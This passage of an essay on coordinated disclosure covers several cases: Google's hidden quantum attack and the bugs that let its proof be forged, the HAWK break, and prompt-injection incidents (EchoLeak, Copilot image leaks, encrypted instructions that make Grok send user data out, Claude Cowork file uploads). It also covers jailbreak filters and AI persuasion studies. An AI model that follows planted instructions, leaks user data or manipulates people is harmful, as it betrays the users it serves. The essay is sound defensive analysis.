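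One bug, in how the checker read operations, let Ryan give some of them an invalid code number so that the checker carried them out without counting them. The other let him use the same qubit as both the input and the output of an operation, which erased whatever the qubit held. A real quantum circuit can't do that because its operations must be reversible. With erasing allowed, Ryan could build the whole calculation from ordinary computer logic, but he still had to work hard to get the number of qubits below Google's.

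Google fixed the bugs, and Babbush and colleagues issued a revised paper on 15 April. The forgery showed that a valid proof was weak evidence until someone had examined the code that did the checking, though it didn't show that Google's original claim was false. Ryan could examine that code only because Google had published it with clear instructions for using it. As Trail of Bits puts it, such systems "redistribute trust" from scientific experts to software and the people who write it. A researcher who wants to prove that a technique exists while withholding it therefore needs to publish the method of proof in full.

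Trail of Bits also points out that a zero-knowledge proof can show that a repair is urgent but doesn't replace publishing the details later. Defenders may need those details, and other researchers can't easily improve on work they can't see.

### Two months of secrecy

Craig Gidney, a Google researcher and co-author of the paper, had found the cheaper method about a year before the announcement. He explains in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (Gidney, 2026) that he had meant to publish it as usual, until others questioned whether that was wise. The proof was a compromise. He thought it possible, though not likely, that a quantum computer able to break these codes would exist within years, before some companies had replaced their encryption. But he and his colleagues "didn't expect the proofs to survive the year".

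The controls lasted two months. In 2026, André Schrottenloher of Inria, a French research institute, published *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms*, which describes circuits that use about 1.5% more qubits than Google's but 6.5% to 10% fewer Toffoli gates. He released the code, following the field's usual practice of making results reproducible, and didn't discuss Google's reasons for secrecy at length.

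Google's earlier publications had given him the main idea. Four months before the announcement, the team had published a paper on a different quantum algorithm that included a way to multiply numbers using fewer qubits. The method runs Euclid's algorithm for finding common divisors, keeps a compact record of its steps, and replays the record on a second pair of numbers. This saves space because the computer doesn't have to store both pairs at once. Multiplication is also the most resource-intensive part of point addition. According to Gidney, anyone could have worked out the secret by reading the two papers together.

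A startup that withholds a technique for fooling support agents may likewise have already described most of it in a blog post about browser agents. Before agreeing to an embargo, the startup should check how much of the technique a competent reader could reconstruct from its published work.

Progress then continued in public through an open contest, described in *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026), in which more than 100 people and their AI agents tried to improve a point-addition circuit. Each entry's score was the number of qubits multiplied by the average number of Toffoli gates, so lower was better. Entrants built on one another's published circuits, and by 26 July the best score was about 1.50 billion, half of Google's 2.99 billion. The contest's task was slightly easier than Google's, but a version adapted to the full attack scored about 1.96 billion after allowing for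 occasional errors, still a third below Google's figure. Justin Drake of the Ethereum Foundation co-wrote both Google's paper and *ECDSA.Fail*.

### Gidney's reasons for publishing openly

Gidney now thinks that researchers should publish such work, and gives three reasons why announcing a hidden result is a bad way to keep it secret. He tried the method himself and enjoyed it, so his change of mind carries some weight. But quantum code-breaking is an unusual field, and his reasons don't all apply equally well elsewhere.

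Announcing that you have a solution and won't share it makes people look for it. Gidney thinks publicity could multiply the number of people working on a quantum computing problem by a hundred, because the field is so small. He says the contest was a direct result of Google's paper. Schrottenloher's improvement is weaker evidence, because he already designed this kind of circuit and might have found it anyway. Many more people are already trying to manipulate AI agents, so an announcement would attract proportionally fewer newcomers. It could still direct existing attackers to a particular product, and redirecting an AI agent that searches for flaws takes very little effort.

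Researchers work differently when they know a problem can be solved. Gidney cites George Dantzig, who as a student solved two open problems in statistics because he thought they were homework. A zero-knowledge proof strengthens this effect by removing any doubt that a solution exists. In this case, it also gave competitors exact numbers to aim for. With AI agents, the effect applies more to a warning about one product than to a general warning. Anil Madhavapeddy's agents, for example, needed only a rough description to find the flaw in his web library.

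**Coercion.** The proof hides the secret but reveals who has it to criminals and governments. Gidney gives the example of someone beating a researcher until the researcher talks, which would be a serious concern if a working quantum computer existed and only one team knew how to use it efficiently. A startup with an unpublished attack on AI agents is more likely to face hacking or a stolen laptop than violence. It can reduce the risk by reporting through a coordinator that keeps its name private, or by storing only the working attacks it needs.

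These are mostly objections to announcing a secret. A researcher who tells only the affected vendor avoids much of the attention and the clues that an announcement creates, but the public gets no warning. Google could not have fixed the problem with a quiet report to one company, because thousands of organisations have to replace their encryption and need a reason to hurry.

The timing also makes this case hard to generalise from. The circuits are useless until someone builds a suitable quantum computer, so the two-month embargo gave no protection against an attack, and publishing them in March would have caused no immediate harm. Two months of secrecy is plenty if an attack works today and the vendor can fix it in three weeks. The experiment shows that a well-advertised technique can be hard to hide for long, which matters most when the repair takes years.

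### HAWK, withdrawn in a day

In July 2026 Anthropic published the full details of an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature method meant to resist quantum computers. HAWK was one of nine candidates in the third round of a competition run by the US standards agency, NIST, and nobody had deployed it.

Researchers had already published part of the route to the attack. Van Gent and Pulles (2025), in *HAWK*, proved that finding a certain hidden symmetry in HAWK's mathematics would halve its security in bits. Pulles, who also helped design HAWK, and van Gent didn't know whether an attacker could find a suitable symmetry. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found one after about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). Green (2026), in *Some thoughts about Anthropic’s new cryptanalysis results*, noted that the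 attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics and mainly extended well-known tools.

Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June and also gave advance copies of the paper to the US government and industry partners. On 28 July it published the paper, along with code that recovers keys for HAWK-256, a small version the designers had released as a target for attackers. The attack cut the expected work from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, about 67 million times fewer, and took under four hours on one large server. The Hacker News (2026) reported that for HAWK-512, a version meant for real use, the attack reduced the estimate from 2¹⁵⁰ steps to 2¹⁰⁸, which is still far more than any computer can perform.

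The designers withdrew HAWK the next day, and NIST's *Round 3 Additional Signatures* now marks it as withdrawn. Doubling its parameters would have restored its security but made it uncompetitive, because HAWK's main attraction was its efficiency. The decision was less sudden than it looks, since the designers had known about the attack for weeks. This was coordinated disclosure with a short embargo, followed by full publication.

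Open publication made the claim easy to check. A cryptographer confirmed the result on NIST's public mailing list within about five hours, according to Qtonic Quantum (2026), a company that sells cryptographic assessments. Earlier, in late June, *Cryptanalysis of HAWK* (Nelson, Limbrey and colleagues, 2026) had claimed a far more powerful attack that would have broken HAWK efficiently at any size. Saarinen (2026) published a rebuttal ten days later, with all the code and data, and Nelson and colleagues eventually acknowledged the mistake. If they had withheld their method as too dangerous to publish, the error could have survived much longer.

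The embargo may also have been close to failing. Qtonic Quantum reports that another researcher disclosed a weaker attack on HAWK, developed with GPT-5.6 and drafted on 17 July, while Anthropic's result was still private. The attack used a different mathematical approach from Anthropic's, but it shows that someone else was using AI to look for weaknesses in the same design during the same few weeks.

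HAWK was an easy case for openness because it had no users to protect and its designers could remove the danger by abandoning it. By contrast, nobody can withdraw elliptic-curve cryptography in a day. Anthropic made the same distinction and asked academics, governments and companies to work out what researchers should do when an AI model breaks a system that people depend on.

### Independent reviewers and two weeks of rumours

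Unreleased Claude models found a quantum algorithm that, in theory, weakens the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two of the US standards meant to replace elliptic curves. Anthropic shared drafts with independent cryptographers and the US government on 16 November, then published everything on 30 November.

The details stayed private for those two weeks, but people learned that a secret existed. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) describes days of rumours, including a *Guardian* report that AI labs were holding back discoveries that might threaten the security of the whole internet. On 29 November, *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* (Otto, 2026) reported the launch of the Cryptography Incident Review Group, whose 21 members come from universities and companies. Several had already received Anthropic's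 results.

In an assessment published alongside the papers, the group said that at the key sizes people actually use, the new attack would need far more computation than the best existing attacks, which are themselves hopelessly impractical. The group described the scale as "galactic", according to The Hacker News' *Claude AI Finds Quantum Attack on ML-KEM and ML-DSA Math* (2026). It expected others to improve the attack but couldn't say whether those improvements would ever threaten the standards.

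These reviewers judged how much the finding mattered, which Google's zero-knowledge proof could not do. A small company could use the same approach for an attack on AI agents by asking two or three respected outsiders to reproduce it privately and publish a short statement. Readers would have to trust the reviewers, but not complicated proof software. Anthropic's papers also came with computer-checked proofs of 132 main statements, though readers still have to judge whether those formal statements match what the papers claim.

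The group advised organisations to keep moving to the new standards. A company that stopped because of the rumours would have spent longer relying on elliptic curves, which a quantum computer could break with far fewer resources.

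## Can manipulation flaws be fixed while they are secret?

Companies rarely respond to a manipulation technique by withdrawing the agent, as HAWK's designers withdrew HAWK, so an embargo is useful mainly if somebody can repair the flaw before the secret gets out. What a repair involves depends on the kind of finding:

| Finding | What a repair changes | Who can make it | What remains afterwards |
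|---|---|---|---|
| A flaw in one product's permissions or data flow | The software around the model | The product's maker | Attackers may still fool the model, but not by this route to this harm |
| A payload that works on one model | A filter or the model's training | The model's developer | Reworded versions may work |
| A technique that works across models | Filters and training at several companies, sometimes a new kind of defence | Every affected developer | New variants, and models nobody updates |
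| A way in which agents manipulate people | Rules for agents and platforms | No single organisation | People are as persuadable as before |

A single attack often involves more than one of these. Guan's hijack of three coding agents worked because the planted text fooled the models and because the agents could reach secret keys. Retraining the models would address the first problem, and taking away the keys would address the second.

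### An argument against private reporting

Michael Bargury, who co-founded the agent security company Zenity, thinks vendors are wrong to ask researchers to report every successful injection in private. The argument in *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection* (2025) goes roughly like this:

1. Nobody can fix prompt injection, because it comes from a design choice and not from a bug.
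2. Blocking a particular prompt therefore does little to protect users, since another will turn up, often on the same day.
3. A vendor that calls the problem "fixed" makes users feel safe, although an attacker who takes control of the agent can still do anything the agent can do.
4. Every agent trades power against risk. Users can't judge that trade, or press the vendor to change it, without vivid examples of what can go wrong.
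5. Private reporting hides the examples, so it takes away users' informed choice.

The first premise is well supported if it means that nobody can eliminate the problem. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, is unlikely ever to be fully "solved". The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned the same month that such attacks "may never be totally mitigated", as BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says AI browsers may always be vulnerable to prompt injection attacks* reported. But both organisations recommended ways to reduce the damage, much as banks stop some fraudulent payments without eliminating fraud.

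The second premise follows from the first only if blocking a particular prompt is all a vendor can do. The fifth premise equates private reporting with permanent silence. Some bounty contracts do require that silence, but a researcher can also give the vendor the payload and warn the public on the same day.

Bargury would treat injections like malware. Nobody reports each new virus privately to Microsoft or Apple. Security companies share it publicly as soon as possible, "or rather its hash", a short fingerprint that identifies a file without revealing its contents. A hash helps defenders recognise a virus without helping anyone run it. But anyone can copy and use a published injection, and publishing only its hash would achieve almost nothing, since changing one word changes the hash. Malware researchers also practise a kind of tiered disclosure. On VirusTotal, which Bargury gives as an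 example of open collaboration, anyone can look up a hash, but only approved customers can download the live file.

The disagreement is narrower than the essay's title suggests. Bargury accepts that vendors make mistakes and that disclosure helps when they can correct them, but wants reports to address the agent's architecture rather than a specific prompt. The remaining questions are how often the architecture is at fault and whether a report about a specific prompt can lead to a fix that also works against other prompts.

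### Closing the route

Some flaws in AI products have little to do with the model. Constantin describes one that the company Manifold Security published in July 2026. Anthropic's browser extension, Claude for Chrome, waited for the user to click before it ran any of nine built-in tasks, but it didn't check whether a person had made the click. Another extension could fake the click and have Claude read the user's email, documents and calendar. Browsers mark which clicks come from a real user, so a developer can fix this with an ordinary check. An attacker can't get past that check with clever wording.

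Other repairs remove something the attacker needs without making the model harder to fool. Chat assistants often display images from the web, and a hijacked assistant can leak data by requesting an image from the attacker's server with the data in the image's address. Microsoft had limited 365 Copilot to images from trusted domains, but as Willison explained in 2025, the list was fairly long and included a domain that would pass requests on to other sites. Researchers at Aim Labs used that gap in an attack called EchoLeak, which needed only an email to the victim. They reported it privately, and Microsoft repaired it on its own servers before they published in June 2025.

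Legit Security showed GitHub that Copilot Chat could leak private code through images, and in August 2025 GitHub took the blunter approach of stopping the chat from displaying images at all. Legit Security published the details in October. An attacker could presumably still plant instructions that Copilot Chat would follow, but those instructions could no longer send code out through an image. Losing images was a minor inconvenience for users.

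These cases contradict the second premise, at least for product flaws. The vendors repaired the flaws in secret, and the repairs didn't depend on recognising a prompt. Such repairs also make it easy to tell when an embargo can end, because the tester only has to check whether the image still loads. With a retrained model, the tester has to measure how often the attack succeeds and decide what rate is acceptable.

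Closing one route doesn't close the others. EchoLeak got past an earlier repair, and in August 2026 researchers described another attack that made 365 Copilot leak a password, according to SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026). But an engineer can list the ways a product sends data out, which nobody can do for all the sentences that might fool a model.

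### Filters that learn from one example

For a payload, the vendor has to block versions it hasn't seen. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested a way to do this in *Rapid Response*. They gave the defender as little as one successful example of each of six known jailbreak strategies. A language model then wrote 1,000 imitations of each strategy, asking for various harmful things. They used these imitations, along with harmless conversations, to train a filter that checks what users type before the main model sees it.

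The filter cut the success rate of new attacks that used the same strategies by a factor of more than 240, averaged over three models. Against a held-back variant of each strategy, such as the same trick in a different code or with an extra instruction added, it cut the rate by a factor of more than 15. Much of the improvement came from the imitations. The filter let through about 12% of attacks across both sets when trained on only the original examples, and about 1.3% with all the imitations. A simpler defence that searched for patterns in the text did well on familiar attacks but noticeably worse on the variants, as one would expect from David C's warning about phrase filters.

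So a report about one prompt can lead to a repair that covers many. This is much better than Bargury's second premise implies, though the test conditions favoured the defence. All six strategies were already public, and the researchers chose the variants themselves before any attacker had responded to the filter. Peng and colleagues say attackers who know how the defence works may be able to design attacks that evade it.

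Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a larger test of the same method, using about 16,000 prompts that people had written to try to get past the company's safeguards. Anthropic sorted the prompts by date, trained a filter on imitations of the earlier half, and tested it on the later half. The later prompts' success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%. Building the filter took 30 to 40 minutes and checking it took an hour or two, though deploying it could take days. The test is better evidence of how quickly a vendor can build a fix than of how little it needs to see, because the filter was based on thousands of prompts and both halves came from the same testing campaign. The filter also wrongly blocked 21.5% of one set of difficult biology questions, up from 17.9%.

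Filters can stop some attacks before anyone reports them. Anthropic trained one on artificial examples generated from written rules about what the model may discuss, and reported that jailbreaks succeeded 4.4% of the time, compared with 86% without the filter. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (January 2026) described a newer version that testers attacked for more than 1,700 hours without finding a single jailbreak that reliably produced detailed answers to all the forbidden questions about weapons.

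### From jailbreaks to hijacked agents

All of these experiments involve users who ask a model for something forbidden. It's much less clear that the methods work as well against indirect prompt injection. A developer can write a rule against explaining how to make nerve gas, but an email agent has to send files routinely, and whether it should send a particular one depends on who asked. Meta's detectors did about as well as chance on the emails that falsely claimed a manager's approval. A filter trained on imitations of those emails might do better, but it would have to let through every email in which the manager really had approved something.

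OpenAI's response to the resignation email is the closest thing to a real test. OpenAI retrained its browser agent, strengthened the safeguards around it, and released the update to all users before publishing the example, so it repaired the model while the example was still secret. But it gave no attack success rates from before or after the update, so outsiders can't tell what share of such attacks it stopped.

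Unlike the Linux patches that gave away Dirty Frag and Meltdown, these repairs can be made without ending the secrecy. When a developer retrains a model that it runs on its own servers, or changes a filter there, attackers have no code to compare. Someone already using the technique may notice that it has stopped working, but nobody else learns anything from the repair. This doesn't apply to open-weight models, because people can download the old and new versions and compare them.

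The damage an attacker can do before the repair also matters. Peng and colleagues warn that responding quickly may not be enough where a single failure causes serious harm. Anthropic relied on quick responses to weapons jailbreaks partly because it thought an amateur would need dozens of answers over weeks or months to build a weapon. It expected a highly effective public jailbreak to be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. For an agent that can make payments, a jailbreak that worked even one day in ten would be a disaster, since the attacker needs to succeed only once.

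This strengthens the case for private reports. If a vendor waits to see attacks in use, its first example comes from a victim, whereas a researcher can supply one before anyone has lost anything.

### How long a repair takes and how long it lasts

Anthropic said it could often adjust its filters within one to ten days, but that attacks revealing a fundamental weakness might need new defences that take weeks to months. On those figures, an embargo of two or three weeks would be generous for a single payload, but ninety days might not be enough for a technique. A technique that works on several companies' models, as many did in Gray Swan's contest, may need even longer, because publication isn't safe until every developer has made its own repair.

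A fix can also become less effective over time. For *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023, and trained a filter on the first month. Without retraining, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months. When they retrained it every week, using its own classifications as labels, it missed only 0.3% overall and wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless requests. The data are old, and the researchers assumed that attackers weren't deliberately working around the filter, so a filter that isn't retrained might well decay faster today.

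Retraining a filter on its own verdicts works only while attacks change gradually, because the filter can't learn from an attack it doesn't recognise. Piet and colleagues therefore tried a second method, which tests a prompt's effect rather than its appearance. It attaches the suspicious part of the prompt to questions already known to be harmful and checks whether the model answers them. This method missed more attacks overall than the retrained filter but caught some new kinds that the filter had missed. A vendor could similarly test a suspicious email on a copy of the agent that has only fake data.

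Bargury's third premise holds up well here. A vendor that calls a model-level fix permanent misleads its customers. It would be more honest to say which version it tested, when, and how often the attack and its variants still succeeded. The researcher who reported the flaw should repeat the test just before publishing, because a later model update can bring back an old weakness.

### Told in June, still leaking in August

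On 3 June 2026 the security company Adversa AI told SpaceXAI that a web page could make its assistant Grok give away a user's data if the user simply asked for a summary of the page. According to Adversa AI's *Zero-click Grok data theft* (2026), the page contained encrypted instructions that filters couldn't read. Grok decrypted them with its own tool for running code, then treated the result as its own output and trusted it. It sent the attacker the user's name, approximate location, subscription level and all their prompts from the conversation, and the user saw no warning.

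SpaceXAI acknowledged the report but didn't say when it would repair the flaw. Adversa AI followed up on 4 and 10 August and got no answer. The attack still worked on 19 August, and Adversa AI published its account the next day without the payloads. Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026) also reported that Grok was still leaking data at publication. SpaceXAI does not seem to have announced a repair since.

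The Grok attack supports Bargury less than it first seems to. Ars Technica concluded that language models can't solve the root cause of prompt injection, but Adversa AI says this attack can be stopped without repairing the model. The software around Grok could ask the user before it contacts an unfamiliar site, or a separate copy of the model with no tools could read the page. Adversa AI sells this kind of protection, so it has an interest in recommending it. The advice still makes sense, because the leak required untrusted text, private data and an outside connection, a combination the Frontier Model Forum tells developers to avoid.

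The harmful part of the finding was therefore a flaw in one product, which is the easiest kind to fix in secret, but the vendor apparently left it unfixed for 11 weeks. Users gained nothing from the secrecy during that time. Adversa AI doesn't mention setting a deadline. Under CERT/CC's normal 45-day deadline, the public would have learned of the flaw on 18 July.

In December 2024 the security researcher Johann Rehberger published *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok*, which describes an earlier way to make Grok leak users' messages. Three volunteers confirmed that it worked on the first try. The company said the flaw had no practical impact, and Willison quotes Rehberger as saying he went public because it had closed all the reports as "Informational". A researcher who knows that a vendor has dismissed reports like this before should probably offer it a short embargo and set the end date in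 the first email.

Anthropic, like SpaceXAI, left a reported flaw open. In January 2026 PromptArmor showed that hidden instructions could make Claude Cowork, Anthropic's new agent for office tasks, upload a user's files to an attacker's account. Rehberger had reported the underlying weakness to Anthropic in October 2025, before Cowork existed. Anthropic acknowledged it but didn't fix it, then released Cowork with the same weakness. This weakness was also in the data flow, since the agent's sandbox blocked most of the internet but allowed uploads to Anthropic's own service without checking whose account would receive them.

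Adversa AI used the same technique as a jailbreak on Gemini and got it to produce instructions for an incendiary weapon. It didn't tell Google, because Google's disclosure programme excludes jailbreaks. By August the attack was working much less often on Gemini anyway, but Adversa AI can't say whether Google had changed its filters, its model or both. Google had largely closed the flaw without a report, perhaps without knowing it, while the company that had received a report left its flaw open. One pair of cases proves little, but a drop in an attack's success rate doesn't show that disclosure caused it.

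The Grok publication also bears on Bargury's fourth premise, that users need vivid examples. Adversa AI released a video in which Grok leaks a conversation about someone's health. The code and addresses are blacked out, so viewers can understand the danger without receiving a payload. But the written account explains the technique in enough detail that a capable reader could probably rebuild the attack. Adversa AI could have released something like the video in June, with advice not to have Grok summarise unfamiliar pages in a private conversation, and withheld the technique until SpaceXAI had fixed the flaw or run out of time.

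### When the flaw is in people

Findings about how agents manipulate people are harder to fit into any of this. Two cases from 2025 had very different outcomes.

In December, *Science* published a study by Kobi Hackenburg, Ben Tappin and colleagues, some of them at the UK AI Security Institute. It tested how well conversations with 19 language models could change the minds of almost 77,000 people in Britain on 707 political issues. Training a model specifically to persuade increased its effect by up to 51%, and changing its instructions did so by up to 27%. Tailoring the arguments to the individual made much less difference. The models were most persuasive when their replies contained many factual claims, but the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make those claims less accurate.

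The other case involved r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI to write more than 1,700 comments there without telling anyone. Some comments were written as if by a rape victim or a trauma counsellor. For some replies, the researchers also used a model to guess the original poster's age, sex and politics from earlier posts. They reported in a draft that the AI comments changed people's minds three to six times as often as human comments.

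The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025. They asked the university to stop the paper, arguing that publication would encourage more research on people who hadn't agreed to it. The university at first thought suppressing the results would be disproportionate. After a public outcry and a threat of legal action from Reddit, the researchers decided not to publish.

The researchers withheld the paper because of how they had done the research, not because it would have taught propagandists too much. Withholding it makes sense as a penalty, since researchers who deceive people shouldn't get a publication out of it. But it was useless for keeping the findings secret, because the draft had already circulated and newspapers had reported its main result. The public lost a proper account of the data and methods. The claim that AI was three to six times as persuasive is still widely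 known, but other researchers can't easily check it. By contrast, researchers can criticize the *Science* study in the normal way, and its participants had agreed to take part in research.

If the Zurich team had been worried about misuse, it isn't obvious what an embargo could have achieved, because no vendor can release a fix for the people who read Reddit. In the earlier calculation, secrecy looked best where no repair existed, but a business with a vulnerable agent could at least remove one of its tools, and people have no comparable safeguard. Without a repair to wait for, an embargo also has no natural end, unless a particular date matters. For example, a team that discovered a much better way to sway voters three weeks before an election could reasonably wait until voting had ended.

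Parts of such a finding may still be worth withholding for longer. Campaigners could immediately use a model already trained to persuade, which is a finished tool like the generator that writes injections. The general result that factual claims persuade people is much less dangerous to publish, since political consultants have presumably suspected it for years. Publishing it also helps journalists and regulators, who might otherwise focus on personal targeting even though training a model to persuade has a larger effect.

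Sometimes one part of the finding is a flaw that a particular company can fix. If the Zurich researchers had worked out how their accounts escaped Reddit's checks for automated users, they could have told Reddit and delayed publishing for a few weeks while it improved the checks, as is usual for product flaws. There is no equivalent company to tell first about the discovery that people change their minds when a stranger invents a sympathetic life story.

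## How can a small startup vet recipients credibly?

If particular companies can act on a finding, the startup that holds it has to decide which of them to trust and persuade everyone else that it chose fairly. Outsiders have reason to be suspicious, because the startup may sell protection against the attack it is withholding, want press coverage, or owe a customer a favour. Background checks don't show that the choice was fair, because the startup can check every applicant thoroughly and still pick companies it has ties to.

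Vetting recipients is hard even for a large company. Microsoft has far more lawyers and investigators than any startup, but at least one of the outside companies it has shared unpublished flaws with since 2008 broke its promise to keep them secret.

### Microsoft's early warnings

Microsoft publishes most of its security fixes on one Tuesday each month. Security companies used to work out each flaw from its fix, as attackers do, so their products could block attacks on it. The Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP) sends those companies technical details before the fix comes out. One of them, Sourcefire, said this cut the time it needed to build a detection rule from about eight hours to two, according to Microsoft (2009).

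In March 2012 Microsoft fixed a critical flaw in Remote Desktop, the Windows feature for controlling a computer remotely. Code that triggered the flaw appeared online within hours, according to SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Drops Chinese Vendor From MAPP After NDA Violations*. Luigi Auriemma, who had discovered the flaw, recognised part of the code as his own. He had given it to the Zero Day Initiative (ZDI), which buys flaws from researchers and reports them to vendors. ZDI denied leaking it. The code also contained markers that Microsoft's security team used.

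That month, Microsoft's *Proof-of-concept code available for MS12-020* (Wee, 2012) said only that the code appeared to match details partners had received under a strict NDA. In May, after an investigation, Wee's *MAPP Update* announced that Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, a Chinese network security company, had broken its NDA and that Microsoft had removed it from the programme. This establishes the breach but leaves DPTech's motive unclear.

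Later cases are much less certain. According to a Bloomberg report carried by Claims Journal, *Microsoft Curbs Early Access for Chinese Firms to Notifications About Cybersecurity Flaws* (2025), in 2021 Microsoft suspected at least two other Chinese partners of leaking flaws in its Exchange email software before a worldwide hacking campaign. Microsoft doesn't seem to have confirmed those leaks publicly.

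In the 2025 case, a Vietnamese researcher demonstrated a weakness in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, at a hacking competition in Berlin in May. Microsoft scheduled the fix for 8 July. It notified MAPP partners on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Probes Whether Chinese Hackers Used Security Alert to Exploit SharePoint Flaw*. Microsoft's analysis in *Disrupting active exploitation of on-premises SharePoint vulnerabilities* (2025) suggests that attackers were trying to exploit the flaws as early as 7 July. The attackers included two groups that Microsoft links to the Chinese state. Attackers eventually broke into more than 400 companies and government agencies, including the agency responsible for America's nuclear weapons.

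Security experts quoted in The Wire China's *Microsoft's Hacking Headache* (2025) thought the timing and the simultaneous attacks by several groups pointed to a leak. Dustin Childs of ZDI also suspected a MAPP partner. They may be right, but ZDI ran the Berlin competition and had itself handled the flaw. Other people also had nearly two months after the demonstration to look for it. Microsoft investigated and would say only that there were "multiple working theories on the cause".

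Microsoft tightened the rules anyway. It no longer gives partners code that demonstrates a flaw if their country requires them to report vulnerabilities to the government. In August 2025 it said those partners would get a general written description at the same time as the fix. Its current rules give them six hours' notice, while other partners get 24 hours or five days, depending on their record. Microsoft also has an invitation-only tier for companies that help test its guidance. The reporting duty is reason enough for these restrictions, so they don't prove that a leak occurred in 2025.

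Six hours' notice may also be less of a hardship than it sounds. If Sourcefire's figure still holds, a company with full details needs about two hours to build its protection, and any notice beyond that mostly gives a leaker more time. A startup could set its own notice periods the same way, by asking recipients how long the work takes.

### What identity checks miss

DPTech was a real security company, and so were the other MAPP partners that later caused concern. One was Positive Technologies, a Russian company that the US government sanctioned for helping Russian intelligence with hacking operations, according to Security Conversations. Verifying an applicant's identity is worth doing because it keeps out impostors, but it doesn't show whether a genuine company will keep a secret or whether its government will let it.

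Public records can help a startup vet recipients. The Wire China found 19 Chinese companies among roughly 100 partners in Microsoft's MAPP. A vulnerability database run by China's Ministry of State Security listed 12 of the 19 as technical support units, and ten of those held a rank that requires reporting at least 20 flaws a year. Anyone could have found this competing obligation by comparing two public lists, though it doesn't show that any of the 12 passed on Microsoft's secrets.

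There is still a good argument for checking people as well as content. *Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) argues that filters can't reliably recognise dangerous requests to biological AI tools, because nobody can reliably predict what a new biological design will do. It proposes three tiers of customer checks, modelled on the anti-money-laundering rules that banks follow. Agent manipulation poses a similar problem, because an email that hijacks an agent may look like any other email.

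When an applicant says they work for a company, the basic check is to look the company up in a business register, find its switchboard number without relying on the application, and call to ask for the applicant. An email address at the company's domain is weaker evidence, because an attacker may have taken over the account.

### Need, references and promises

The startup should then ask what the applicant will protect. A good answer is specific, such as "We run the support agent for 300 online shops and can change its attachment settings tonight", and the startup can check most of it. "We take AI security seriously" doesn't show a need. Microsoft also requires its partners to report back, ten days after each monthly release on how useful the information was and 30 days after it on which flaws they protected customers against. Partners who fall short can lose their places. A startup could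 ask for one short report after two weeks. A recipient that has done nothing with the technique by then probably didn't need it.

References help when the startup chooses whom to call. Someone at the applicant's institution who knows about the project is more useful than a friend the applicant suggests. But references favour people with connections. One small foundation that NTI studied had mostly shared its datasets with people it already knew, so it saw no need for formal checks. This takes little effort and is often safe, but a stranger with a better reason to ask would have had no way to get the data.

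Recipients also need to know how far they can pass the material on. Security teams commonly use the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), a set of labels maintained by the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams:

| Label | Who may see the material |
|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individuals who received it |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know |
| TLP:AMBER | The same people, plus clients who need to know |
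| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not the public |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone |

The difference between the two amber labels matters here because a vendor's clients may include thousands of businesses that run its agent, so sharing under plain AMBER could come close to publication. A payload should normally be RED and a technique AMBER+STRICT. The labels prevent misunderstandings between people who mean to cooperate, but they have no legal force of their own.

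An NDA is legally enforceable, but mostly after the damage is done. DPTech had signed one, and the penalty Microsoft announced was expulsion, which at least ended DPTech's monthly supply of valuable information. A startup with a single finding has nothing further to withhold, and it probably can't afford to sue a company on another continent. The contract is still useful because it settles honest disputes about what a recipient may do. It should end on a fixed date, or earlier if the technique becomes public, so that it doesn't stop defenders from discussing something attackers already know. It should also let recipients tell the startup about other affected products.

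### Marked copies

The code leaked in 2012 contained Auriemma's own work and Microsoft's markers, which pointed to MAPP as a whole. If each partner had received a slightly different copy, the leaked file could have pointed to one company.

The startup can vary harmless details in a written payload, such as a greeting or a date format. If it chooses between two wordings in each of *n* places, it can make 2*ⁿ* different copies, so six places are enough for 64 recipients. It has to test every version, since a small change in wording can stop an attack from working. It also needs a private record of who received which copy.

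A careful leaker can defeat marking by rewording the text, and two recipients who compare their copies will see where the marks are. Marking also can't trace someone who explains the technique over the phone. Even a successful trace identifies only the company whose copy leaked, and that copy may have been stolen. Marking is useful mainly as a deterrent, so the startup should tell recipients about it.

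### Running the test for them

The startup can avoid many of these problems by running the attacks for the applicant instead of handing them over. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) applies the same principle to model access. Customers of certain security products receive suggested patches or alerts from the model but can't give it instructions. Anthropic considers this much less risky than direct access.

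If the startup tests an attack on an agent running on the applicant's servers, the applicant can read the attack in its logs, and the company that supplies the model may be able to read it too. To keep the attack secret, the startup has to run a copy of the agent on its own machines, with invented customer records. Some applicants can't supply a copy, and others won't want a small security company to have one. The startup then has to treat the test as a disclosure and vet the applicant accordingly. Repeated pass-or-fail tests can also help a dishonest applicant develop a similar attack, so the startup should limit the number of attempts.

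### How larger programmes check people

OpenAI and Anthropic both give approved security professionals access to models that refuse less. OpenAI's programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, started in February 2026 with automated identity checks and later added tiers, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. OpenAI now calls it Daybreak. Individuals show a government ID and go through checks run by an outside company, Persona, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. They must also log in with a physical security key, which makes a verified account harder to steal.

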